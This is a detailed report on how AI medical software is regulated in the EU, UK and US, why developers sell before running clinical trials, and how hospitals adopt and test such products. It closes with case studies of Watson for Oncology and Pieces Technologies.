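Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, the maker of every medical device must carry out a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date. The evaluation can use the maker's own studies, published research or data from an equivalent device. To rely on an equivalent device, the maker must show that it has sufficient access to that device's data. This makes it harder than in the US to build long chains of devices that each rely on an earlier device's evidence. The maker must also plan how to collect clinical data after the device goes on sale.

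The EU regulation covers more decision support than US law does. Software that gives information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It must therefore be reviewed by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in the highest class. A program that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms would therefore usually need outside review in Europe, while the FDA would not review it.

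European law still doesn't generally require proof that software improves patients' health. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, a review that discusses US and European authorisation, says that clearance typically rests on diagnostic performance instead of patient outcomes. The new rules also don't yet fully apply to some devices that reached the market under the older, looser directives, which can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions. This may help explain why Antonissen and colleagues found no published paper for a third of the radiology products on sale in Europe.

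RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) argues that the US is the stricter market and that its patients lose out. In the reviews it cites, 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU and 8% in the US, and the FDA had authorised one of 26 pathology products sold in Europe and Britain. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can report 124 findings abroad but only five in the US. The two doctors who wrote the article have ties to Harrison.ai through board service and research.

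Some companies may never have applied to the FDA, so these gaps don't show that it is rejecting good products. Most of the pathology products apparently lack peer-reviewed external validation, so American patients may not be missing much. The complaint that patients are missing out is more convincing for eye care, where most products have at least one published study and doctors can treat the diseases the software finds.

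The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements for high-risk AI, which includes any AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body has to assess. Makers must meet standards for data quality, risk management, human oversight and accuracy, but none of these requires a trial of patient benefit. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

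### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical software under regulations from 2002, which follow the EU's older directives. These rules put much software in the lowest class, so its makers can declare compliance themselves. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the European CE mark. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates these devices, also runs the AI Airlock, which *Addressing Bias, Privacy, Security, and Patient Autonomy in Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Healthcare* describes as a "sandbox" for testing AI medical devices. In such a scheme, companies and regulators can work out what evidence a new kind of product needs, but taking part doesn't show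 that a product works.

British rules for generative AI products remain unsettled. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, UK and US regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to such products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

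## Why do startups and other developers sell before they have clinical evidence?

A trial can take longer than a startup's funding lasts, and a good result often brings in little extra income. Investors, insurers and hospitals mostly reward companies for getting a product cleared and sold, whether or not it helps patients. Large companies face many of the same incentives, and recall data don't show that startups are the main problem.

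### Trial costs and a startup's cash

*Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) describes a real but unnamed startup that made a monitoring device for children in hospital. The company had about a dozen staff and had raised $10 million, mostly from venture investors. It needed a study at four children's hospitals to support a 510(k) application. Many AI startups are in a similar position, though the paper doesn't present this device as an AI product.

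On average, 64 weeks passed between the company's first contact with a hospital and that hospital's first patient. Contract negotiations took 41 weeks and budget negotiations 36, with some overlap. The first approval from a shared ethics board took 42 weeks, but approval for later hospitals took only about four. The study cost about $500,000, not counting the company's own staff, overheads and supplies. Nearly half went to developing the protocol, overseeing the trial and getting regulatory advice.

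The company had planned to enrol more than 75 patients. Enrolment was slow and money was tight, so it applied to the FDA with fewer than two-thirds as many. The FDA asked for more data, which delayed the decision. This is one case, and the pandemic and the difficulty of recruiting sick children slowed the trial. Hunter and colleagues also cite a broader analysis in which device trials took a median of 134 days to set up.

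Larger trials can cost far more. In *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US*, Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues (2022) estimated that the average main study of a high-risk therapeutic device, such as a pacemaker, enrols 565 patients, takes 57 months and costs $30.7 million in 2018 dollars. They excluded diagnostic devices and all devices that take the 510(k) route, so most AI companies would pay less. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* cites an older average of $12 million per trial, in 2004 dollars, across 28 randomised trials.

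The amounts startups raise vary just as widely. Rock Health's *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026) gives a median of $14 million for US digital health funding rounds in the first half of 2026. For 2025, HealthLeaders reports the average size of a Series A, usually a company's first large venture round, and BioPharma Dive reports the average for a Series C, a later round.

| Study or funding round | Amount |
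|---|---|
| Startup's study at four hospitals, without its own costs | $0.5 million |
| Median digital health round, first half of 2026 | $14 million |
| Average Series A in 2025, without the biggest venture firms | $18.9 million |
| Average Series A in 2025, with them | $24.1 million |
| Average main study of a high-risk therapeutic device | $30.7 million |
| Average Series C for an AI company in 2025 | $83.7 million |

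Most funded startups could therefore pay for a modest accuracy study, but a conventional trial of patient outcomes can cost far more. Detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 21,600 patients. *Virtual controls* cites a trial that spent $1,358 to recruit each patient, and at that price recruitment alone would cost about $29 million.

Some companies have raised far more than the median. Twenty rounds of $100 million or more made up 45% of all digital health funding in the first half of 2026. The companies that raised them can't plausibly say they lack the money for a trial.

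### What investors reward

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value healthcare AI startups far more for milestones such as FDA clearance than for evidence of benefit, but they cite other publications for this and did not measure valuations themselves. The closest direct evidence comes from Day and colleagues, whose score for companies' clinical evidence explained only 8% of the variation in how much money the companies had raised. The score was crude, so the true link may be stronger.

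Calling a product AI seems to have helped more with fundraising. According to Rock Health's *2025 year-end digital health funding overview*, companies that used the label raised about 19% more per deal than others in 2025 and took 54% of all digital health funding. Some closed several large rounds within the year. A company that expects to raise money again in 12 months has little reason to start a trial that may need 64 weeks to enrol its first patient. It can show investors a regulatory clearance or a list of new customers much sooner.

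Investors' priorities may be changing. In 2026 Rock Health stopped labelling companies as "AI-enabled", because nearly all of them now use AI, and it describes a renewed interest in measurable outcomes. But trial results were not among the four lasting advantages it heard about most often, which were founders' experience, control over more of the customer's workflow, hands-on installation and partnerships. Some of the partnerships involve clinical validation.

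Several years ago, Bob Kocher, a partner at the venture firm Venrock, told the Los Angeles Times that "most AI products have little evidence to support them". He also said that FDA regulations covered none of the companies he had invested in.

### What payers and customers reward

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, usually pays for a service because it has a billing code, without checking whether the service made the patient healthier. In July 2026, the agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), proposed a new category called "Software as a Medical Service". According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), it would cover 36 codes for outpatient services, including software that analyses retinal images and software that estimates blood flow to the heart from CT scans.

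CMS struggled mainly with how to price an algorithm, because its payment system was built around staff time, equipment and rooms. For 21 of the codes, it proposed to keep payments close to their 2026 level while it works out a permanent method. A company that proves its software prevents heart attacks would then earn the same fee as before. CMS issued the final outpatient rule in early November, as Muoio (2026) reports in *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*. Companies that rely on these codes should check the final terms.

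Medicare generally pays hospitals a fixed amount for each inpatient stay, so a sepsis alert doesn't earn the hospital a separate fee. The hospital buys the alert out of its own budget and recovers the money mainly if it shortens stays or saves staff time. A company may therefore persuade the hospital more easily with an estimate of savings than with a trial that measures survival.

Many customers also buy before they have evidence. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, and the Michigan team published its outside test three years after the model's release. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, ran a randomised trial of Abridge's note-writing software, but *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that UW Health would have bought the licences even without the trial. Rock Health reports that buyers now expect a measurable return and have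 little patience for failed installations. A measurable return is harder to achieve than a good demonstration, but a product can provide one by saving clinicians' time or helping to collect payment on more bills, without anyone checking diagnoses.

### Patient data and frequent updates

Even a cheap retrospective study needs patient records, which a startup has to get from hospitals. At one of the four hospitals in Hunter's case, the data use agreement was the main cause of delay. The hospital worried about giving a company permanent ownership of patient data, even with identifying details removed, so it first allowed only a temporary transfer, which made the data much less useful to the company. Such caution is reasonable, but because of it an independent startup may struggle to test its product at several sites. A records company such as Epic, or a startup that grew out of a medical centre,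 can probably get the data more easily.

Software also changes during a trial. Suppose a trial takes 15 months to set up, 12 to enrol patients and three to analyse, and the company updates its product every three months. By the time the results arrive, the company will have released about ten new versions. It can freeze one version for the trial, but then it must either withhold improvements from its other customers or sell them something different from what it is testing.

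But this is a weak argument against ever running a trial. Much of what a trial measures, such as whether nurses respond to an alert and whether early treatment works, doesn't change when the model improves slightly.

### Two imaginary companies

Imagine two startups with equally good software for warning nurses about deteriorating patients. Both have FDA clearance and $14 million in the bank, the median round in 2026. Company A starts selling immediately, while Company B runs a trial first. All the other figures here are assumptions:

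- Each company spends $500,000 a month on staff and overheads.
- A hospital pays $200,000 a year for the software.
- Company A signs no customers for six months, then one a month.
- Company B's trial takes 30 months and costs $3 million, spread evenly.

| After 30 months | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cash | $14 million | $14 million |
| Staff and overheads | −$15 million | −$15 million |
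| Trial | none | −$3 million |
| Sales so far | $5 million | none |
| Cash | $4 million | −$4 million |
| Customers | 24 hospitals | none |

Company B runs out of money in month 24, six months before its results. It has to persuade investors to put in at least another $4 million while it has neither customers nor evidence.

Suppose Company B raises the money. If the software has an even chance of working, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit that exists, the chance of a good result is 40%. (Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that 75.7% of main device studies lead to an application, but they counted completed studies, which can still have disappointing results.) If investors value a company at five times its yearly sales plus its cash, Company A is worth $28 million. If a failed trial would leave Company B worthless, a good result would have to make it worth $80 million, nearly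 three times as much as Company A, for the trial to be an equally good bet.

Competition makes a trial a worse investment. If Company B publishes a good result, hospitals may conclude that this kind of alert works and buy Company A's version, which is already installed in 24 hospitals. Suppose the result creates $100 million of value for companies that sell such alerts. The trial would be worthwhile for Company B if it kept all of this, but not if rivals took half. Patients would benefit either way, so a trial can be a good investment for the public even when it isn't one for the company that pays for it.

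The result depends on the assumptions. A company with $100 million could survive the wait, and one whose customers insisted on a trial would lose no sales by waiting for the results. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that Company A will eventually lose its customers if its product doesn't work.

### Recalls and the companies behind them

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Faulty diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of these, and delays or loss of function for 44. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

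Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. This share is probably somewhat too high, because recently cleared devices had not yet had time for later recalls. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if companies recalled 3% of validated devices, they would recall about 8% of the others. Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. Their recalls were also larger, averaging about 12,200 units compared with 6,500.

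Whether a company was listed on a stock exchange mattered even more. Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). Their recalled products also lacked validation more often than other companies' recalled products.

| Type of company | Share of its recalled devices without reported validation |
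|---|---|
| Private | 40% |
| Established, listed | 77.7% |
| Smaller, listed | 96.9% |

Lee and colleagues describe these as shares of recalled devices, but the percentages seem to be shares of recalls. They match 6 of 15, 80 of 103 and 62 of 64, and the denominators add up to the 182 recalls. If they are shares of recalls, a device recalled more than once is counted each time, and the figure for private companies is based on only 15 recalls.

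These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that untested devices come mainly from startups, so a hospital shouldn't accept a well-known name in place of a study. But the results don't show that startups are careful. "Private" is not the same as "startup", since some private companies are large and old, and some small listed companies were startups recently. The table also covers only recalled products, so it doesn't show what share of all private companies' devices lack validation. And many startups sell software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device, whose failures would not appear in its recall database.

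The results also don't show that missing validation causes recalls. Listed companies probably sell more units to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to find a fault, and they may have more staff to investigate complaints. The researchers adjusted for the type of company, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for the number of units in use. Some of the devices were machines with AI inside them, and 27 recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which a study of diagnostic accuracy would probably not have prevented. A company that skips clinical studies may also be careless in other ways, which could cause the recalls.

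Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure for faster launches may explain the link between listed companies and recalls, but they had no data on such pressure. They propose that the FDA require prospective testing, or grant clearances that expire unless the company confirms its results. Either measure could be worthwhile even if the cause of the link remains unknown. Recalls are a poor measure of the main problem, which is products that work as designed but do not help patients, because nobody has a reason to recall them.

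### The developers' case for selling early

Developers have a good argument that low-risk products need less evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants regulators to raise their evidence requirements gradually as risk increases. It warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the dangers. A tool that drafts a summary for a doctor to check against the original does not need a trial that measures deaths, and requiring one would mostly protect large companies from competition.

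They also argue that delay harms patients, which can be true. If CONCERN's adjusted result is correct and its icon prevents about one death for every 300 patients, a one-year delay at hospitals with 60,000 similar stays a year would lead to about 200 more deaths. But this calculation applies only to a product that helps, and before a trial neither the company nor the hospital knows whether theirs does. CoMET's trial found no improvement, so waiting a year for a display like that would have done patients little harm.

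The Chamber adds that badly designed rules could discourage investment. The current rules don't seem to have done so, since US digital health companies raised $11.1 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Rock Health Q3 2026 Market Update*). Stricter rules still could, especially for small companies that can't spread the cost of a trial over many products.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the Los Angeles Times that developers have a financial incentive to make their products safe, because investors won't be happy if people die. That incentive is strong when a failure is obvious and easy to trace, but much weaker when it is hard to trace, as with a missed diagnosis.

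### Trials inside the health record

A hospital can reduce the cost of a trial by using its electronic record system to enrol patients, assign them at random and collect the results. Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested a model that predicts blood clots in children this way. The trial, called CLOT, covered 17,000 hospital stays in 15 months. The software scored every child daily, but only the teams treating children in one group saw the scores, along with a recommendation to give high-risk children a blood thinner.

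The model predicted clots accurately, but the clot rate was the same in both groups. Doctors followed the recommendation only 25.8% of the time, because they feared the drug would cause major bleeding. None of the children who received it on the model's recommendation had a bleeding complication. The hospital therefore learned, with little extra work for its staff, that it had to deal with doctors' reluctance before it could expect the model to help.

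*Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial at six Emory hospitals. The software looks for sepsis patients who may do better with an intravenous fluid other than the usual saline. When a doctor orders saline for one of these patients in the intervention group, the record system suggests an alternative. Using standard tools within Epic, the trial screened more than 361,000 emergency visits and randomised 2,012 patients. It has not yet shown whether patients do better. Before the trial began, the team ran a silent test on 25 patients, discovered that the system was replacing missing vital signs with zeros, and fixed the fault.

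Both hospitals were testing models that their own researchers had worked on. A startup would need a customer willing to run a trial, with staff who can build it into the electronic health record. UW Health's trial of Abridge shows that this is possible with a commercial product. The hospital system could not give the software to every clinician at once, so it used a stepped-wedge design, in which participants get access in stages and the order is random. This is a strong answer to the argument about delay, because a hospital that has to stagger its rollout anyway can randomise the order without increasing the average wait.

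Even a cheap trial can deter a company that fears a bad result. A hypothetical Company C sells as quickly as Company A but has its customers randomise their rollout, at an extra cost of $500,000. If a failed trial would lose it half its customers, worth $12 million, and the chance of success is 40%, a good result must add about $19 million to the company's value to justify the trial. That is much less than the extra $52 million that Company B needed, but the figure would still be $18 million if the trial were free. A company that is already selling well may therefore prefer not to find out whether its product works.

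### Whether trials paid off

IDx Technologies tested IDx-DR, its software that screens for diabetic eye disease, in a clinical study before selling it. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company worked with the FDA for eight years and tested the product on 900 patients at 10 primary care offices before its authorisation in 2018. IDx could then sell the first AI product that makes a screening decision without a doctor, and began installing it in clinics and grocery stores. Medicare also has a billing code for automated analysis of retinal images, but a code generally covers a type of service, so rivals can benefit from it too. IDx is a private company, and its return on the study isn't public.

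HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow to the heart from CT scans, also sponsored several large studies, including a randomised trial. It listed on the Nasdaq in August 2025, while still making a loss. Investors were evidently willing to back a company with that much evidence, but reaching that point took well over a decade and a great deal of their money.

The monitoring startup in Hunter's case paid for a study and still had to collect more data. In breast screening, Lund University led the MASAI trial, so the maker of Transpara did not have to organise it alone. Competing mammography products may also benefit from the result.

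These cases suggest that a trial is most likely to pay off when a company can't enter a market without one, though they are too few to show whether trials usually pay off. IDx's product replaces a doctor's decision, so the company could not easily have sold it by showing that it was similar to an older device. Most companies selling software that assists a doctor have an easier route to market.

### How payers could change the incentive

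Abulibdeh and colleagues want insurers to tie payment to demonstrated benefit instead of regulatory status. If hospitals and insurers paid the two imaginary companies half price until a trial showed a benefit, Company A would be worth $13.5 million after 30 months instead of $28 million, so selling without evidence would be much less attractive. To match Company A on average, Company B would need a good trial result to make it worth about $44 million, down from $80 million.

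For Company C, a good trial result would restore the full price and add $12 million to its value, while a bad one would drive away half its customers, and that half is now worth $6 million. With a 40% chance of success, the company would gain about $0.7 million on average by running the trial, even if success brought no new customers and rivals copied everything it learned. Cheap trials and conditional payment therefore work better together than separately.

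Medicare is testing conditional payment in its ACCESS model, a voluntary 10-year programme for managing chronic conditions with technology (CMS, 2025). It began in July 2026. Health care providers receive a fixed payment for each patient, but they get the full amount only if patients achieve measurable clinical outcomes, according to Mondaq's *Access Granted Outcome and Value Based CMS Model for Digital Health Management*. McDermott+'s *ACCESS + TEMPO* adds that CMS will publish a directory of participants with their results, adjusted for how ill their patients were. A startup whose software helps patients could therefore earn more and advertise its results.

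But payment for outcomes doesn't show that the software caused them. Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA Unveil a Digital Health Pilot for Chronic Conditions* says the payment model measures improvement or control from each patient's starting point. People often join such a programme after an unusually high blood pressure reading, and their next reading is likely to be lower whatever the software does. Providers could also favour patients who are likely to improve anyway. CMS could address both problems by randomly assigning some willing patients to start later and comparing them with those who start immediately.

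A comparison group is especially important because a linked FDA pilot, TEMPO, lets companies use some digital devices in ACCESS before the FDA has authorised them. A startup in the pilot can earn money while it collects evidence, which Company B could not do. Without a comparison group, though, that evidence may not be good enough to justify the early access.

Germany has used a similar exchange since 2020 for health apps that doctors prescribe. A maker without proof of benefit can apply for a provisional listing, normally for a year. Public insurers pay for the app during that time while the maker runs a comparative study. If the study fails, the app can lose its listing. The maker largely sets its own price during the first year, so insurers may pay a lot for an app that turns out not to work. A lower provisional price would reduce that waste and keep the incentive to run the study.

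In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to use, can recommend a promising product for a limited period while its maker collects specified evidence. This is weaker than the German scheme because it doesn't guarantee funding. But the company learns which study the health service wants, so it is less likely to pay for one that no buyer finds useful.

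## What does missing evidence do to hospitals, clinics and their patients?

When a company hasn't tested its product properly, hospitals and clinics have to test it themselves or use it without knowing whether it works. In 2024, fewer than half of the US hospitals with predictive AI consistently checked it on their own patients. The money and staff time that hospitals and clinics lose are fairly easy to estimate, but nobody has counted the patients who are harmed.

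### Why buyers can't tell good products from bad ones

The seller of a sepsis alert knows how often it failed in testing, or knows that nobody measured this, but the hospital usually sees a brochure and a demonstration. A seller who picks the patients for the demonstration can choose ten whose sepsis the software caught. The hospital would learn little even from a random sample of ten sepsis patients, because a product that catches only 80% of cases has about a one in nine chance of catching all ten. If everyone in the demonstration has sepsis, the hospital learns nothing about false alarms.

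In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose a good alert is worth $300,000 a year to a hospital, a bad one is worth nothing, and half of all alerts are good. A hospital that can't tell them apart should pay no more than $150,000 a year. If the maker of a good alert needs $200,000 a year from each customer to cover its costs, including a trial, it can't sell at that price. It has to skip the trial or leave the market, and hospitals are left with worse products.

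Hospitals can easily mistake FDA clearance for proof of benefit. The American Hospital Association warns hospital leaders in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing on people.

### What the gap costs

A hypothetical hospital has 20,000 admissions a year, 800 of them with sepsis. It buys an alert that catches 60% of the sepsis cases, and one alert in five is correct, which is within the range found for Epic's second sepsis model. Staff will then respond to 2,400 alerts a year, 1,920 of them false. At ten minutes each, the false alerts take up 320 hours a year.

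That is a manageable amount of time, and it may be worthwhile if the true alerts help. But if the seller had quoted a positive predictive value of 90%, from a test set in which half the patients were ill, the hospital would have expected about 53 false alerts and nine hours of work, and planned its staffing around those wrong figures. Nurses who expected nearly every alert to be right would soon learn to distrust them. If doctors gave antibiotics after one false alert in ten, 192 patients a year would receive drugs they didn't need.

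Local testing also costs money. If 200 hospitals each spend $30,000 checking the same product, they spend $6 million in total, whereas the startup in Hunter's case paid about $500,000 for its study. Hospitals would need to do some of this testing anyway, because the product's accuracy varies between hospitals, but much of it repeats a study that the seller could have done once.

Many hospitals run a pilot instead, but a pilot can easily end without showing whether the product works. A three-month pilot on a few wards might include 1,000 patients. If 2% of them would normally suffer serious harm and the product prevents a quarter of those cases, the hospital would see 15 cases instead of 20, a difference that could well be due to chance. Managers may then ask staff whether they like the product. But staff can like a product that barely improves their decisions, as the health workers in Kano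 did.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a tool for advising cancer doctors, built with IBM's Watson technology. The tool never got beyond pilot testing, and the hospital meanwhile moved to a new records system that was incompatible with it. University auditors reviewed the spending and contracts but took no position on whether the tool worked.

A hospital that discovers a problem with a product may find it hard to stop using it. If it signed a three-year contract for an alert at $200,000 a year and learns after six months that the alert doesn't help, it still owes $500,000. By then staff have built their routines around the alert. The hospitals in Wong's study of the Epic model could not turn off their alerts even for research.

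An AI product is hardest for a hospital to drop when it comes from the company that supplies the hospital's electronic records system. The hospital can switch off one model, but a rival's model may not fit as smoothly into the existing records system, and replacing that system is a major project. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI used at least one model from their records company.

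### Patients harmed or missed

Patients can be harmed when the software is wrong and nobody catches the error, or when the hospital spends its money and attention on a product that does nothing, when extra nurses or a better sepsis protocol would have helped. The first kind of harm often doesn't appear in incident reports, and the second never does. According to 24x7 Magazine, the AHA has asked the FDA to change its adverse event reports to better capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms.

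A hospital may need to look deliberately for errors that affect one group of patients more than others. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) cites a case from 2019 in which a commercial algorithm chose patients for extra support by predicting how much their care would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm treated them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%. The algorithm predicted costs well, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

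### How many hospitals use AI

The best figures on hospitals' use of AI come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Richwine and colleagues analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025 and weighted to represent the whole country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI.

| Use of AI in 2025 | Share of US hospitals |
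|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded consultations | 73% |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |

The share of hospitals using generative AI built into their electronic records nearly doubled in a year, from 32% to 61%. Richwine and colleagues say that use of generative AI more than doubled, but they compare the 32% with a newer figure that counts all generative AI, not only the kind built into the records.

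The researchers also report that generative AI overtook predictive AI for the first time. This is less certain, because the share of hospitals with predictive AI built into their records systems apparently fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. So many hospitals are unlikely to have switched their models off. The drop may instead reflect the 2025 survey's separate questions about AI inside and outside the records system. The analysts may also have treated "don't know" answers differently.

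A smaller survey from 2026 had similar results. The market research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives at 120 health systems, 75% of which were using at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

### How many hospitals test it

Paige Nong and colleagues published the first national figures on local testing in *Health Affairs* in 2025, using the AHA's 2023 survey. According to the University of Minnesota, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Everson and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 2024 survey, counting a hospital only if it ran a check on most or all of its predictive models.

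| Local check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 66% |
| Bias | 44% | 53% |
| Monitoring after the model goes live | not asked | 53% |
| All three | not asked | 47% |
| None of the three | not asked | 33% |

Some of the hospitals in the last row tested a few of their models, so the row doesn't mean that a third of hospitals tested nothing.

Useful testing is probably less common than the table suggests. Hospitals reported on their own testing, and the survey did not ask how they did it. A hospital could answer "yes" after a careful silent run on 10,000 patients or after a brief look at 50 records. The AHA acknowledges in *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) that the depth of evaluation varies.

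There seem to be no newer national figures on local testing, because Richwine and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 survey doesn't cover it. Generative AI spread through hospitals in 2025, but the earlier surveys asked only about tests of predictive models. Everson and colleagues say methods for checking generative AI are still emerging, so hospitals probably test it less thoroughly than predictive models.

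Hospitals that test most carefully seem to adopt generative AI more slowly. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already had it in 2024 with those planning to add it within a year. Among these hospitals, those that ran all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely, after adjustment, to already have it than those that ran only one. The researchers think the careful hospitals were waiting for stronger evidence. Their figures also imply that among hospitals with both predictive and generative AI in 2024, about 23% ran none of the three checks on most of their predictive models.

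### Large systems and small hospitals

Wealthier and larger hospitals are more likely to have AI. The table gives Everson and colleagues' figures for the share of hospitals that had generative AI built into their records in 2024. Critical access hospitals are small, mostly rural hospitals with no more than 25 beds.

| Hospitals | Already using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Major teaching hospitals | 54% |
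| Non-teaching hospitals | 26% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 39% |
| Independent hospitals | 16% |
| Urban hospitals | 36% |
| Rural hospitals | 25% |
| Critical access hospitals | 24% |

The differences persisted in 2025. After adjusting for size, location and other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a health system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Hospitals with the highest operating margins were also more likely to use both, by 13 points for predictive AI and 11 for generative AI. Critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely to use predictive AI, but there was no clear difference for generative AI, perhaps because a note-writing tool needs less integration with the records system.

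The AHA warns that for rural and independent hospitals this technology gap "can become a care gap", but that is true only if the technology works. A rural hospital may have lost nothing by not buying a sepsis alert that has no evidence behind it. Patients face a greater risk at hospitals that can afford to buy such a product but not to test it.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals that had higher margins, belonged to health systems or built their own models. Hospitals that relied on their records company's algorithm tested less. Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients.

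Even a well-funded small hospital can't properly test a model's accuracy by itself, because it sees too few patients with the condition. A test of sensitivity that is only modestly precise needs about 139 such patients. A system with 50,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 4% will see that many in less than four weeks. A critical access hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and the same rate will need about three and a half years, by which time the seller will probably have replaced the model.

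Rural hospitals cannot easily rely on research done elsewhere. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found only 14 studies of predictive models. In one, researchers tested their model somewhere other than where they had built it, and two evaluated a model in a clinical trial. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examines a model in use at an academic medical centre in Tennessee and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural communities. It concludes that smaller hospitals have trouble adjusting such models with their own data alone, although supplementing that data can help.

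Clinics are probably in an even weaker position than hospitals. A practice with five doctors is unlikely to employ anyone who can run an accuracy study, and the AHA's survey doesn't cover such practices.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software ranked possible treatments and cited supporting research. IBM had not shown in a trial that patients did better when their doctors used it.

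Customers mostly judged the software by how often it agreed with their own doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that it agreed 33% of the time in Denmark, and 12% of the time for gastric cancer in China. The Danish hospital avoided an expensive mistake by running a fairly cheap test of the software on its own cases and then dropping it.

The 12% agreement was the lowest figure in a study of 362 Chinese patients with several types of cancer; for ovarian cancer, agreement was 96%. The researchers thought that differences in the available drugs and in patterns of disease explained much of the disagreement. A recommendation that is reasonable in New York can be useless in a Chinese hospital that treats stomach cancer with other drugs.

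Agreement with local doctors is also a poor measure of quality. If the doctors are wrong, software that agrees with them is wrong too, and if two treatments work equally well, disagreement does no harm. Software that always recommends what the doctors had already chosen also can't improve their decisions. To learn whether Watson's advice was better, a hospital would have needed independent specialists to compare the doctors' treatment plans with the software's without knowing which was which, and ideally a trial that followed the patients.

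Abulibdeh and colleagues write that hospitals adopted Watson for Oncology "after FDA clearance", but IBM seems never to have obtained clearance for it. IBM sold the product as decision support that left the choice to the doctor. If researchers who study FDA clearance can assume that a famous product had it, a busy purchasing manager could easily do the same.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that used generative AI to summarise hospital patients' condition and treatment for the staff caring for them. At least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the model made up.

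The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged after an investigation that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. In September 2024 he announced a settlement, in which Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor confirm them. It also agreed to tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

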